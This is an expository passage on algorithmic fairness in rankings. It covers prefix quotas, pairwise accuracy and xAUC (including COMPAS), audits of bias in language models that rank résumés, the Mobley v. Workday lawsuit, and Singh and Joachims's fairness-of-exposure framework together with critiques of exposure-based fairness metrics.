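The prefix tests count how many members of a group appear, regardless of merit. FA\*IR moves a protected candidate up when the minimum requires it, however much lower she scores than the person she passes. It reports the resulting loss but doesn't limit it. LinkedIn's rule also sets a maximum for each group. If half the qualified candidates are women and the ten best are all women, DetGreedy allows only five of them into the top ten. FA\*IR sets no maximum and would keep all ten.

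Both algorithms also accept the scores within each group as they are. At LinkedIn, these scores reflect both candidates' qualifications and their willingness to answer recruiters. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that members of a group that has rarely used the site may get low scores simply because the model has little data on them. Re-ranking would then move up the group's most active users, who may not be its best candidates.

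An employer may have to merge rankings from several interviewers instead of sorting applicants by a single score. Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, study how to find the merged ranking with the smallest total distance from the interviewers' rankings while keeping each group's share of the top k within set bounds. They measure distance by the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each candidate moves between two rankings. Between ABC and CAB, A and B each move one place and C moves two, so the distance is 4.

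Chakraborty and colleagues give the first efficient algorithm that always finds the best top-k list. They write the task as a linear program whose constraints guarantee an optimal solution in whole numbers, so they avoid rounding, the step where similar methods tend to break the fairness bounds. For a ranking of all candidates, they guarantee a total distance at most twice the minimum, where the best earlier guarantee was three times. However, their bounds apply at one cutoff and not at every prefix, so an employer could meet them even with all the women at the bottom of the top k.

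Checking every prefix prevents that arrangement but still counts all places within a prefix equally, even though higher places receive more attention. A ten-place list that alternates man, woman, man, woman passes both FA\*IR's test and LinkedIn's at every rank when the target is one half. Under the usual logarithmic discount for position, the five men receive 25% more attention than the five women, because a man comes first in every pair. If the same pattern recurs in every search, the difference accumulates even though every list passes both tests. Removing it requires a criterion that adds up each group's exposure instead of counting its members.

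## Errors on pairs: recidivism scores and automated hiring tools

A list can contain the right number of women at every rank and still pass over the women who would do the job best, because prefix counts don't measure merit. Equalized odds takes merit into account, but it applies to yes-or-no decisions, and a ranking gives none until somebody picks a cutoff. Ranking someone who would fail at the job above someone who would succeed is an error wherever the cutoff falls, and one group may suffer more of these errors than another.

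### Counting misordered pairs

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, define a ranking's accuracy separately for each combination of groups:

A(a > b) = P(f(x) > f(x′) | y > y′, x in group a, x′ in group b)

Here f is the score that sorts the list and y is the outcome. A(a > b) is the chance that the list places a candidate from group a above one from group b, given that the first has the better outcome. This is called within-group accuracy if a and b are the same group and cross-group accuracy if they differ. Pairwise equal opportunity requires all these accuracies to be equal. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity for classifiers, but it adds no further requirement for pairs, because any misordering places one person too high and the other too low.

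Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, studied yes-or-no outcomes and named the cross-group accuracy xAUC. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a standard measure of how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case. xAUC(a, b) is the same chance when the positive case comes from group a and the negative case from group b.

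Suppose that eight people apply for a job, four from group A and four from group B, and half of each group is qualified. A program scores them from 8 down to 1:

| Score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |
| Qualified | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Within each group, every qualified applicant ranks above every unqualified one, so both within-group accuracies are 100%. Qualified members of A outrank unqualified members of B in all four pairs, so xAUC(A, B) is 100%. But qualified members of B outrank unqualified members of A in only one pair of four, so xAUC(B, A) is 25%. The overall AUC is 13 out of 16, or 81%, which does not show this difference.

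The program ranks people well within each group, but its scores for B are too low overall. Adding 3.5 points to each B score would put all 16 pairs in the right order without changing the order within either group. It would also treat people differently because of their group, which anti-discrimination law may not allow.

### COMPAS as a ranking

The maker of COMPAS defended its recidivism score partly by pointing out that the AUC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou showed why a similar AUC is not enough to establish fairness. They trained their own model on data about 6,167 defendants because COMPAS's ten-point scores were too coarse for the analysis. They treated not reoffending within two years as the positive outcome, so a higher score means a lower predicted risk of reoffending.

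| Chance of a correct ordering | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffender above a reoffender of the same group | 74% | 70% |
| Non-reoffender of this group above a reoffender of the other group | 60% | 81% |
| Non-reoffender of this group above any reoffender | 70% | 78% |
| Any non-reoffender above a reoffender of this group | 77% | 64% |

Within groups, the model is slightly more accurate for Black defendants. When it compares a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who did, it ranks the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. A coin toss would give 50%. The gap of 21 percentage points is far larger than the standard errors of about two points. The last two rows show that much of it comes from white reoffenders whom the model treats as safe. It ranked fifteen of them as safer than nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

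A different learning method, designed for ranking, gave almost the same gap. The problem also appeared in a model of heart disease, where the AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. A man who developed the disease outranked a woman who did not 80% of the time, but a woman who developed it outranked a man who did not 74% of the time. If doctors used the score to decide who gets preventive care first, women who needed it would more often wait behind men who did not.

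Whether such a gap is unfair depends on the same question that divided ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS. The model's scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. When base rates differ, calibration makes the groups' average scores differ too, which tends to produce a cross-group gap. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns everyone their group's average. This model is calibrated, but it ranks all of one group above all of the other. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling the gap unfair assumes that innocent people should face similar risks regardless of group, even if reoffending is more common in one group.

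They also tried to remove the gap by rescaling Black defendants' scores along a curve that kept their order. This brought the two cross-group accuracies to about 72% each and lowered the overall AUC only from 0.743 to 0.730. But the same adjusted score would then mean a different risk for each group, and Kallus and Zhou present the adjustment as an illustration. They recommend using xAUC to diagnose a score and leave open whether to correct it.

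### Training a ranker on pairs

Beutel and colleagues at Google applied the idea to a live recommender system. They treat a click as the positive outcome and ask how often the system ranks an item that a user clicks above a relevant item that the user ignores. They compare only items that held users' interest equally after the click, so that the measure doesn't reward clickbait.

Cross-group accuracy matters here because overall accuracy doesn't show whether a clicked item ranks below items from its own group or from the other group. Suppose there are three items from group A and three from group B, and a user clicks A1 in the order A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and B1 in the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Both clicked items rank above two of the other five, but A1 ranks below only one item from the other group, while B1 ranks below all three.

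Position bias makes past clicks a poor guide to what users want, so the team ran an experiment on a small share of requests. They put two randomly chosen relevant items in the second and third places, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. They then retrained the ranking model with a penalty that grows with the correlation, across pairs, between the clicked item's group and how far the model scored that item above the other.

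The group of concern made up about 0.2% of all items. The table shows how much higher the accuracy was for all other items.

| Comparison | Original model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs within a group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Pairs across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

Users' overall engagement did not change in most of the live tests, but such a small group could hardly have moved the total. Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy for the other items, and the new model ranked the small group's items higher than users' clicks alone would justify. The result is still valuable as a rare measurement on a live system, although the team withheld the product, the group and the absolute accuracies. The method is also more practical than re-rankers like LinkedIn's because it requires group labels only for the experimental pairs, and the team had labels for only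 a small share of items.

Unlike Beutel and colleagues' penalty, Narasimhan and colleagues' method lets the user choose how much unfairness to accept. It maximizes overall accuracy subject to a stated limit on the gap between groups, such as 0.01. Training works like a game between two players, where one adjusts the model to improve accuracy and the other puts more weight on whichever fairness limits the model currently breaks. Training produces a set of models, and the system draws one at random, so the limits hold on average over the draws.

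The next table gives the overall pairwise accuracy on new data, with the gap between groups in parentheses.

| Task and groups | No constraint | Beutel and colleagues' penalty | Narasimhan and colleagues' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching businesses to searches (chains, others) | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.68 (0.00) |
| Finding toxic Wikipedia comments (with or without the word "gay") | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.96 (0.01) |
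| Finding experts on a topic (women, men) | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.54 (0.10) |
| Finding high-crime communities (by share of Black residents) | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.10) | 0.81 (0.04) |

The effect of fairness on accuracy varies widely. In the search for experts, the unconstrained model used gender as a strong sign of expertise and often ranked women above men. Correcting this raised accuracy slightly. In the crime data, accuracy fell by 12 points. The limit of 0.01 did not fully hold on new data in two of the four tasks.

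In the crime task, the attribute is a community's share of Black residents, which has no natural groups. The researchers therefore compare accuracy on pairs where the community that should rank higher has the larger share with accuracy on pairs where it has the smaller share. The same comparison would work for age, using pairs of an older and a younger applicant.

### What pairs leave out

Pairwise accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, wherever it falls in the ranking. Suppose that four women are qualified for a job and four men are not. One list puts a man first, then all the women, then the other men. Another puts three women first, then all the men, then the fourth woman. Each list orders 12 of the 16 woman-man pairs correctly. But a recruiter who reads only the first five names sees all four qualified women on the first list and only three on the second.

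The measure also depends on the set of candidates. Beutel and colleagues assume that an earlier stage of the system, which picks the items to rank, is fair. If a keyword filter removes an applicant, that applicant belongs to no pair, so the filter cannot lower the measured accuracy.

Biased labels are a harder problem. If managers have underrated women for years, a model that ranks an underrated woman below a weaker man is scored as correct on that pair, because its ranking matches the records. Equalizing accuracy on such data does not remove the managers' bias. Narasimhan and colleagues note that comparisons across groups can be less reliable than comparisons within them, for example because people who rate sports videos seldom rate cooking shows. They suggest that one might then equalize only the within-group accuracies. This avoids the worst labels, but it also omits the cross-group comparison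 that revealed the problem in the COMPAS data.

### Language models that read résumés

Employers have begun to use large language models to score and rank résumés. Researchers mostly test these tools with the correspondence audit, a method from labour economics. They give identical résumés different names, so any systematic difference in treatment must come from what the name signals. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names.

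Early studies of language models found similar patterns. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested language models as general text rankers and found that both these models and older neural rankers favoured queries associated with women and with Europeans, according to *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports that Wilson and Caliskan, also in 2024, changed the names on résumés that language models matched to jobs and found racial and gender disparities. It also describes a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, in which several models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names when qualifications were comparable.

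The direction of the bias has since changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points in a recent field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

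These were separate yes-or-no decisions, and a model might behave differently when it compares candidates side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each model rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four. When four résumés differed only in the name, the models always ranked them as tied and usually recognised the request as a fairness test. The study therefore also used sets in which the applications varied in quality and each group appeared equally often at each quality level.

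None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for repeated testing. For hiring, the data rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places. For lending and triage, the data can't rule out larger penalties. Being listed first in the prompt improved a person's rank by 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest group effect in the rankings, although chance could explain the difference between these two effects.

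Other audits found much larger effects of order. Roy and colleagues wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by adding or removing specific qualifications, so they knew which résumé in a pair was stronger. All four models they tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. Changing surnames to ones associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes had no significant average effect, but individual scores could change sharply. One model gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Such gaps went in both directions, which suggests instability more than a consistent bias, though it may still harm individual applicants.

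The rules of a test can create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine smaller models compare résumés that were identical except for a section on community activities and interests. When ties were forbidden, candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the disparity spurious because the forced choices mostly followed the order of presentation and a preference for more complete résumés. This is a fair reading of the models' preferences, but an employer's list usually has no ties, so an audit of a tool that forces an order should force one too.

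Random variation can also look like bias. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) compares six combinations of race and gender. The gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two scores, even if all the differences are noise. An auditor who compares the six-group gap with the difference between two repeated runs will therefore mistake noise for bias, as the researchers did in an earlier draft. After correcting for this in 7,909 decisions by four models, they still found a small effect in some of the hiring tests. White men's names scored lowest, by less than a third of the usual variation between repeated runs.

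A name is only one possible signal of a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. Even with names deleted, Chen and Xiao's models identified an applicant's background from the remaining text in 76% of cases, though this barely affected the job suitability scores they gave.

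The test closest to a complete hiring system is reported in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ranked 100 invented candidates for five jobs. They then added signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability and measured how far each candidate moved and whether they stayed on the shortlist. Scores and shortlists stayed within the chosen tolerances, but the average change in rank was borderline in some cases, which checking only the shortlist would have missed.

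These audits measure whether a group signal changes a candidate's ranking, while xAUC measures something different. Roy and colleagues' résumés would allow a direct test of what xAUC measures, because the stronger candidate in each pair is known. An auditor could give the stronger résumé a name from one group and the weaker one a name from another, then swap the names. If a model picked the stronger résumé less often when it had a name from one group, the model would show the same kind of gap as the COMPAS model.

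### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal challenge to automated hiring is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers. Mobley claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

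In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Gao and colleagues describe them as class-action claims about Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true. In a remark at a hearing, which was not a ruling, a judge also called it "odd" for the company to argue that California's civil rights laws do not apply to the case (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

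One way to prove discrimination in American law is to show disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate. Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines, a rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign. Applying the rule to a ranked list requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can decide the result. Among the eight college applicants sorted by score earlier, the top four include three of the four men and one of the four women, so the women's selection rate is 33% of the men's. The top six include three of each, so the rates are equal. The most relevant cutoffs are where recruiters stop reading, which an employer's records may show.

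Without a cutoff, one can calculate how often a random member of one group ranks above a random member of another. Narasimhan and colleagues call a rate of one half pairwise statistical parity. The calculation uses no information about merit, so an employer could defend an unequal rate by saying that the groups differ in their qualifications. A low xAUC would be stronger evidence against that defence, because it shows that qualified members of one group often rank below unqualified members of another. But employers only learn how well the people they hire perform. Someone would have to judge the other applications without seeing the software's ranking, and those judgments could also be biased.

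Name-swapping tests are less useful for this purpose than their popularity suggests. If changing the name on an application changes the tool's output, that is good evidence of discrimination, because the tool is treating people differently based on a signal of their group. But a tool that ignores names can still have a disparate impact, for example by marking down employment gaps that are more common among disabled applicants, so passing the test is only weak evidence for the defence.

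## Dividing attention among six job applicants

Neither prefix counts nor pairwise accuracy accounts for how much more attention first place brings than second. Singh and Joachims (2018) start from this difference in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. They treat attention as a scarce good that a ranking divides among the people in it, and ask how to divide it fairly while keeping the ranking as useful to the reader as possible.

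Singh and Joachims's main example has six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the three women 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. (The paper prints slightly different numbers in places, but these reproduce its results.) A relevance of 0.79 means that 79% of the employers who run the search would find the applicant suitable. The method takes these figures as given, although Singh and Joachims note that a gap of 0.03 could come entirely from 3% of employers being biased.

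Each rank j has a weight of 1/ln(1 + j), which represents the attention that rank gets. Switching from the base-2 logarithm used earlier to the natural logarithm multiplies every weight by 1.44, so the ratios between weights stay the same.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.443 | 0.910 | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.558 | 0.514 |

Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places. Their average exposure is 1.025 and the women's is 0.564, which is 45% lower. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, but their weights give 45%.) A difference of 0.03 in relevance therefore leads to a large difference in the chance of being noticed.

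### From orderings to a table of probabilities

The usual argument for sorting by relevance is that it serves employers best. This is usually measured by discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the discounted sum of scores from the earlier examples, with relevance as the score. The sorted list has a DCG of 0.82 × 1.443 + 0.81 × 0.910 + ... = 3.8193, and no other order has a higher DCG.

No single ordering can give the two groups equal exposure. The closest puts one man first, the three women next and the other two men last, and the men still get 12% more exposure than the women. Singh and Joachims therefore use a stochastic ranking, a probability distribution over orderings from which the system draws one for each viewer.

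Six people can stand in 720 orders, and for 20 people the number exceeds two quintillion, so a program cannot search over the probabilities of whole orderings. Fortunately, it doesn't need to. DCG and exposure depend only on how often each person appears at each rank, and 36 numbers describe that for six people. Let P(i, j) be the probability that applicant i gets rank j, v(j) the weight of rank j and u(i) the applicant's relevance. Then

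Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) × v(j), summed over all ranks j

DCG = Σ u(i) × Exposure(i), summed over all applicants i

The program finds the table P with the highest DCG that meets three conditions. Each row must add up to 1 because every applicant gets a rank, and each column must add up to 1 because every rank goes to one applicant. The third condition is the fairness constraint, which for equal exposure requires the difference between the men's and women's average exposure to be zero. The DCG and the conditions all use sums of the unknown probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

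One optimal table under equal exposure is:

| Applicant | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.82 | 50% | 50% | | | | | 1.176 |
| Woman, 0.79 | 50% | 50% | | | | | 1.176 |
| Man, 0.81 | | | 50% | 50% | | | 0.671 |
| Woman, 0.78 | | | 50% | 50% | | | 0.671 |
| Man, 0.80 | | | | | 50% | 50% | 0.536 |
| Woman, 0.77 | | | | | 50% | 50% | 0.536 |

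The table of probabilities must be turned into ranked lists to show employers. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that any table of probabilities whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a mixture of complete orderings. To find them, a program picks an ordering in which every placement has a positive probability, subtracts the smallest of those probabilities from each placement, and repeats with what remains. For N people it needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 orderings, or 26 for six people. In this example two are enough. Half the employers see man, woman, man, woman, man, woman, and the other half see the same pairs with the woman first.

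The last step is to draw an ordering with these probabilities. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the viewer's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the candidates in the same order.

### Three ways to define a fair share

Singh and Joachims write three fairness constraints in this form. For each, "average" means the average over a group's members.

- **Demographic parity:** both groups have the same average exposure.
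- **Disparate treatment:** average exposure divided by average relevance is the same for both groups.
- **Disparate impact:** the average click rate divided by average relevance is the same for both groups. An applicant's click rate is exposure times relevance, because an employer has to notice an applicant and also find the applicant suitable.

| Constraint | Women's average exposure, as a share of men's | DCG |
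|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3.8193 |
| Demographic parity | 100% | 3.8031 |
| Disparate treatment | 96% | 3.8044 |
| Disparate impact | nearly 100% | about 3.803 |

Parity lowers DCG by only 0.4%. The disparate treatment constraint lowers it slightly less, because it gives the men 4% more exposure to match their 4% higher relevance. The system can meet this constraint by showing the man-first list to 57% of employers and the woman-first list to 43%.

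The disparate impact constraint gives almost the same result as parity because it divides each group's click rate by the group's average relevance. Higher relevance raises both, so it nearly cancels out when the members of a group have similar relevance. For groups of one person, it cancels exactly and everyone must get equal exposure. This amounts to ranking people at random, so Singh and Joachims doubt that the constraint makes sense for individuals.

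The names of the last two constraints come from American discrimination law, but their meanings differ. In law, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. *Are disparate impact discrimination claims still viable?* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's 1977 statement that "proof of discriminatory motive is critical". The mathematical constraint does not concern motive. Singh and Joachims chose the word "treatment" because they compare showing an item to giving a patient a treatment, with the click as its effect. Enforcing the constraint also requires placing people partly according to their sex, which might itself be disparate treatment in the legal sense.

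Under the law, an employer can defend a neutral practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is necessary for the job. The mathematical version includes merit in its formula instead of allowing this defence. The legal meaning is also in dispute. In a June 9 opinion, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argued that employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. The law firm Ogletree adds that the test in the statute has not changed.

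### When the groups differ in relevance

Parity lowers DCG only slightly here because the six applicants are almost equally suitable. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the men's stayed the same, parity would still produce the same lists, because it does not take relevance into account. An unsuitable applicant would fill every second position, and parity would lower DCG by 21%, from 2.532 to 1.991.

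Exposure in proportion to relevance, which seems the natural remedy, is impossible here. The men are on average 40.5 times as relevant as the women, so they should get 40.5 times the exposure. Even with all the men on top, they get only 1.8 times as much, because the sixth place still has more than a third of the weight of the first. The linear program therefore has no solution with this constraint.

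Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates who belong to neither group, so that the less relevant group can move further down. With logarithmic weights this hardly helps, because attention falls so slowly that the system would have to place the women at around rank 10¹⁷ to bring their exposure down to a fortieth of the men's. A more realistic model would assume that employers stop reading at some point, and would give all later ranks a weight of zero. Whether the constraint can be met, and not just how much it reduces the ranking's usefulness, depends on an assumption about how people read.

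The effect also varies between data sets. Singh and Joachims ranked 25 news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance put the second source's best article fifth, and requiring parity moved it to first or second. The disparate treatment constraint changed the original order very little because that order almost met it already.

Size is another limit, because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of items, so a list of 1,000 items has a million unknowns (Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto, 2024, *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*). Splitting the table into orderings also takes a lot of computation for long lists, and with more than two groups the constraints may contradict each other. Dinh and colleagues replace the strict constraint with an ordered weighted average, which sorts the groups' results before weighting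 them and can therefore give most weight to the worst-off group. This always has a solution, but it no longer guarantees exactly equal exposure.

### Equal exposure for equal relevance

The parity table equalizes exposure between men and women but not within each group. The first man gets an exposure of 1.176 and the third gets 0.536, which is 54% less, though their relevance differs by only 0.02. This gap is wider than the gap between men and women that the table was meant to remove.

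In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to individual items. They hold that items of equal relevance to a given search should have equal expected exposure. Any fixed list breaks this rule when two items are equally relevant. An ideal system would place all relevant items above all others and randomize the order of the relevant items each time. Each item's target is the average exposure it would get from such a system.

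They use a different model of attention, in which a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next with probability γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and only two items are relevant. In a fixed list, the first gets an exposure of 1 and the second 0.5. The target for each is 0.75.

To score a real system, Diaz and colleagues take the squared distance between its exposures e and the targets e*, which they split into parts:

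Σ (e − e*)² = Σ e² − 2 Σ e × e* + Σ e*²

The first part measures disparity, because it grows as exposure becomes more concentrated. The second measures how much of the exposure goes to relevant items, and the third is the same for every system. A fixed list with the best items on top does well on relevance and badly on disparity, while a complete shuffle does the reverse. Most systems can be moved between these extremes by adjusting their randomness, and the resulting curve can be used to compare two systems at the same level of relevance.

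This principle needs no group labels, and it avoids the impossible 40-to-1 ratio because it doesn't require exposure to be exactly proportional to relevance. However, its target depends heavily on which applicants count as equally relevant. If an employer grades all six as suitable, the target is a full shuffle, with a DCG of 3.790, or 0.8% below the maximum. If the employer distinguishes relevance to the second decimal, no two applicants tie, and the target is the original list with all the men on top. The relevance figures are only estimates, which is a reason to prefer broad grades. A separate fairness criterion, described later, deals with uncertainty about relevance.

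Diaz and colleagues also consider readers who stop once they find something good, so the attention at rank 2 depends on who is at rank 1. This is probably more realistic for an employer filling one post, but the linear program no longer works because it requires a fixed weight for each rank.

### Fair on average or fair in every list

Under parity, every list an employer sees gives one sex 33% more exposure than the other, whichever way the coin lands. Computer scientists call fairness on average over the coin tosses *ex ante* and fairness of each resulting list *ex post*, as *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (2023) explains.

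This matters less when there are more draws. If 100 employers each see a separately drawn list, the total exposures of men and women typically differ by about 3% by chance. If a single admissions officer reads a single list, the average does not help the women who happened to be placed lower. Tying the draw to the viewer's identity makes the problem worse for an applicant who depends on one large employer, because that employer sees the same list every time.

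However, the two kinds of fairness suit different claims. A group can have a reasonable share of each list, but individuals can be treated equally only on average, as with the college applicants earlier.

The linear program does nothing to ensure the second, because it uses only the table of probabilities, and different sets of lists can produce the same table. In the parity table, the system can also reverse the order within the second and third pairs, so that half the employers see man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the rest see the same list with men and women swapped. Every probability and the DCG stay the same, but the gap within each list falls from 33% to 18%. The standard procedure for splitting the table into lists may return either set.

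The risk is greater for shares of the top places. Suppose that half the lists begin with two men and half with two women. On average, the top two places include one woman, but no list has exactly one woman in those places. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that lists which meet a group target only on average typically miss it by about √k people in the top k. A top ten that should have five women would thus commonly have two or eight.

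*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) proposes drawing only from lists that meet the group limits. This method uses only the order of candidates within each group, so it works even if scores are biased between groups. But it doesn't control each candidate's chances. Gorantla and colleagues provide both group and individual guarantees. They divide the list into blocks, such as pages of results. Every list must have between a minimum and a maximum number of people from each group in each block, and each person must have at least a given probability of appearing in each block.

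Some tables meet the group limits on average but do not come from any mixture of lists that all meet them, so adding the limits to the linear program isn't enough. Finding the mixture that breaks the limits least often is NP-hard. Gorantla and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only which block each person is in. They solve the linear program, add up each person's probabilities within each block, and split this smaller table into assignments of people to blocks. They prove that there is always a split in which every assignment meets the group limits. The system draws one assignment and sorts the people within each block by relevance.

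The method loses some relevance. For blocks of size k, the expected DCG is at least (v(1) + ... + v(k))/(k × v(1)) of the best possible under the same limits. This bound is 81% for blocks of two and 64% for blocks of four. It is higher when candidates have similar relevance. For relevances between 0.77 and 0.82, it is 98.6% for blocks of two. In the researchers' experiments on real and simulated data, the method met all the limits and lost at most 6% compared with existing methods.

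The guarantee covers which block a person is in but not their position within it. If each pair of ranks must include one man and one woman, sorting by relevance puts the man first, because every man in the example is slightly more relevant than every woman. The men then get 33% more exposure in every list. Tossing a coin to order each pair would make average exposure equal and keep the pairs mixed, at a DCG of 3.8031. Someone who cares about exposure has to add this step, which matters more when the blocks are larger.

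### Faults in the measures

Auditors usually measure how far a system departs from its target by computing a difference or a ratio of exposures. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) tested eleven group measures, six of them based on the constraints above, for thirteen properties one might expect of them, and found that most had only a few.

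The most serious fault is that measures that divide by relevance can reverse their result when the scores are put on a different scale. Singh and Joachims's disparate treatment ratio for the sorted list is 1.75, so the men get 75% more exposure per unit of relevance. Many systems rescale scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The six relevances then become 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the men's average is four times the women's instead of 1.04 times. The ratio for the same list falls to 0.45, which appears to favour the women. Schumacher and colleagues found similar reversals in two of five real searches after adding a constant to every score. An auditor can sensibly divide by relevance only if a score of zero has a clear meaning, such as "no employer would want this person".

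Ratios are also misleading on average. If one man and one woman are equally good and a coin decides who comes first, the ratio of the man's exposure to the woman's is 1.58 in half the lists and 0.63 in the other half. The average is 1.11, although the procedure is fair. The difference between their exposures does average zero, but differences depend on group size. If a lone woman comes last after nine men, the groups' average exposures differ by 0.26. If nine women come after a lone man, they differ by 0.87. Both lists rank the women as low as possible, yet the difference is much closer to zero when women are a small minority, which is when an auditor may most need a warning.

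Two papers from 2026 discuss more problems of this kind. The ratio of exposure to relevance is undefined when an item has zero relevance. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* describes a version that avoids the division by taking two items, multiplying each one's exposure by the other's relevance, and comparing the products. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* shows that some measures have a best score that no ranking can achieve. Suppose the relevances are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, but only the first place gets any attention. Even the best possible list leaves a mismatch of 0.8 for the second item, which a reader may mistake for avoidable unfairness.

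Exposure can still be a useful criterion, and *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) builds on the same table of rank probabilities. But a score gives little information on its own. An auditor should compare it with the best and worst scores possible for the same candidates, which are quick to compute for six people.

### Attention is not income

Applicants want attention only because it can lead to a job. Saito and Joachims show in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) that a system can give an item its fair share of exposure and still leave it worse off than a random ranking would. In their example, the item's expected benefit is 0.28 under fair exposure and 0.35 under random order. This can happen because exposure counts the same no matter who sees the item, so a system can give an item its fair share by showing it to people who don't want it.

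People may also want different things from a ranking. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, give the example of a new brand that mainly wants to become known and an established one that wants sales. They define a seller's gain from each item shown as

attention × (relevance × value of a sale + value of a view)

Suppose each brand has an item with a relevance of 0.2 that gets an attention of 0.5. If the new brand values only views, at 1 each, it gains 0.5. If the established brand values only sales, at 1 each, it gains 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2). Tu and colleagues want each seller's gain to be proportional to a target set for that seller. Proportional exposure is the special case in which everyone values only views and the targets equal average relevance. It is hard to find out what sellers value. Tu and colleagues suggest using prices, costs or the fee a seller would pay for promotion.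 Using the fee would tie a seller's fair share to its ability to pay, and sellers would have a reason to misstate their preferences.

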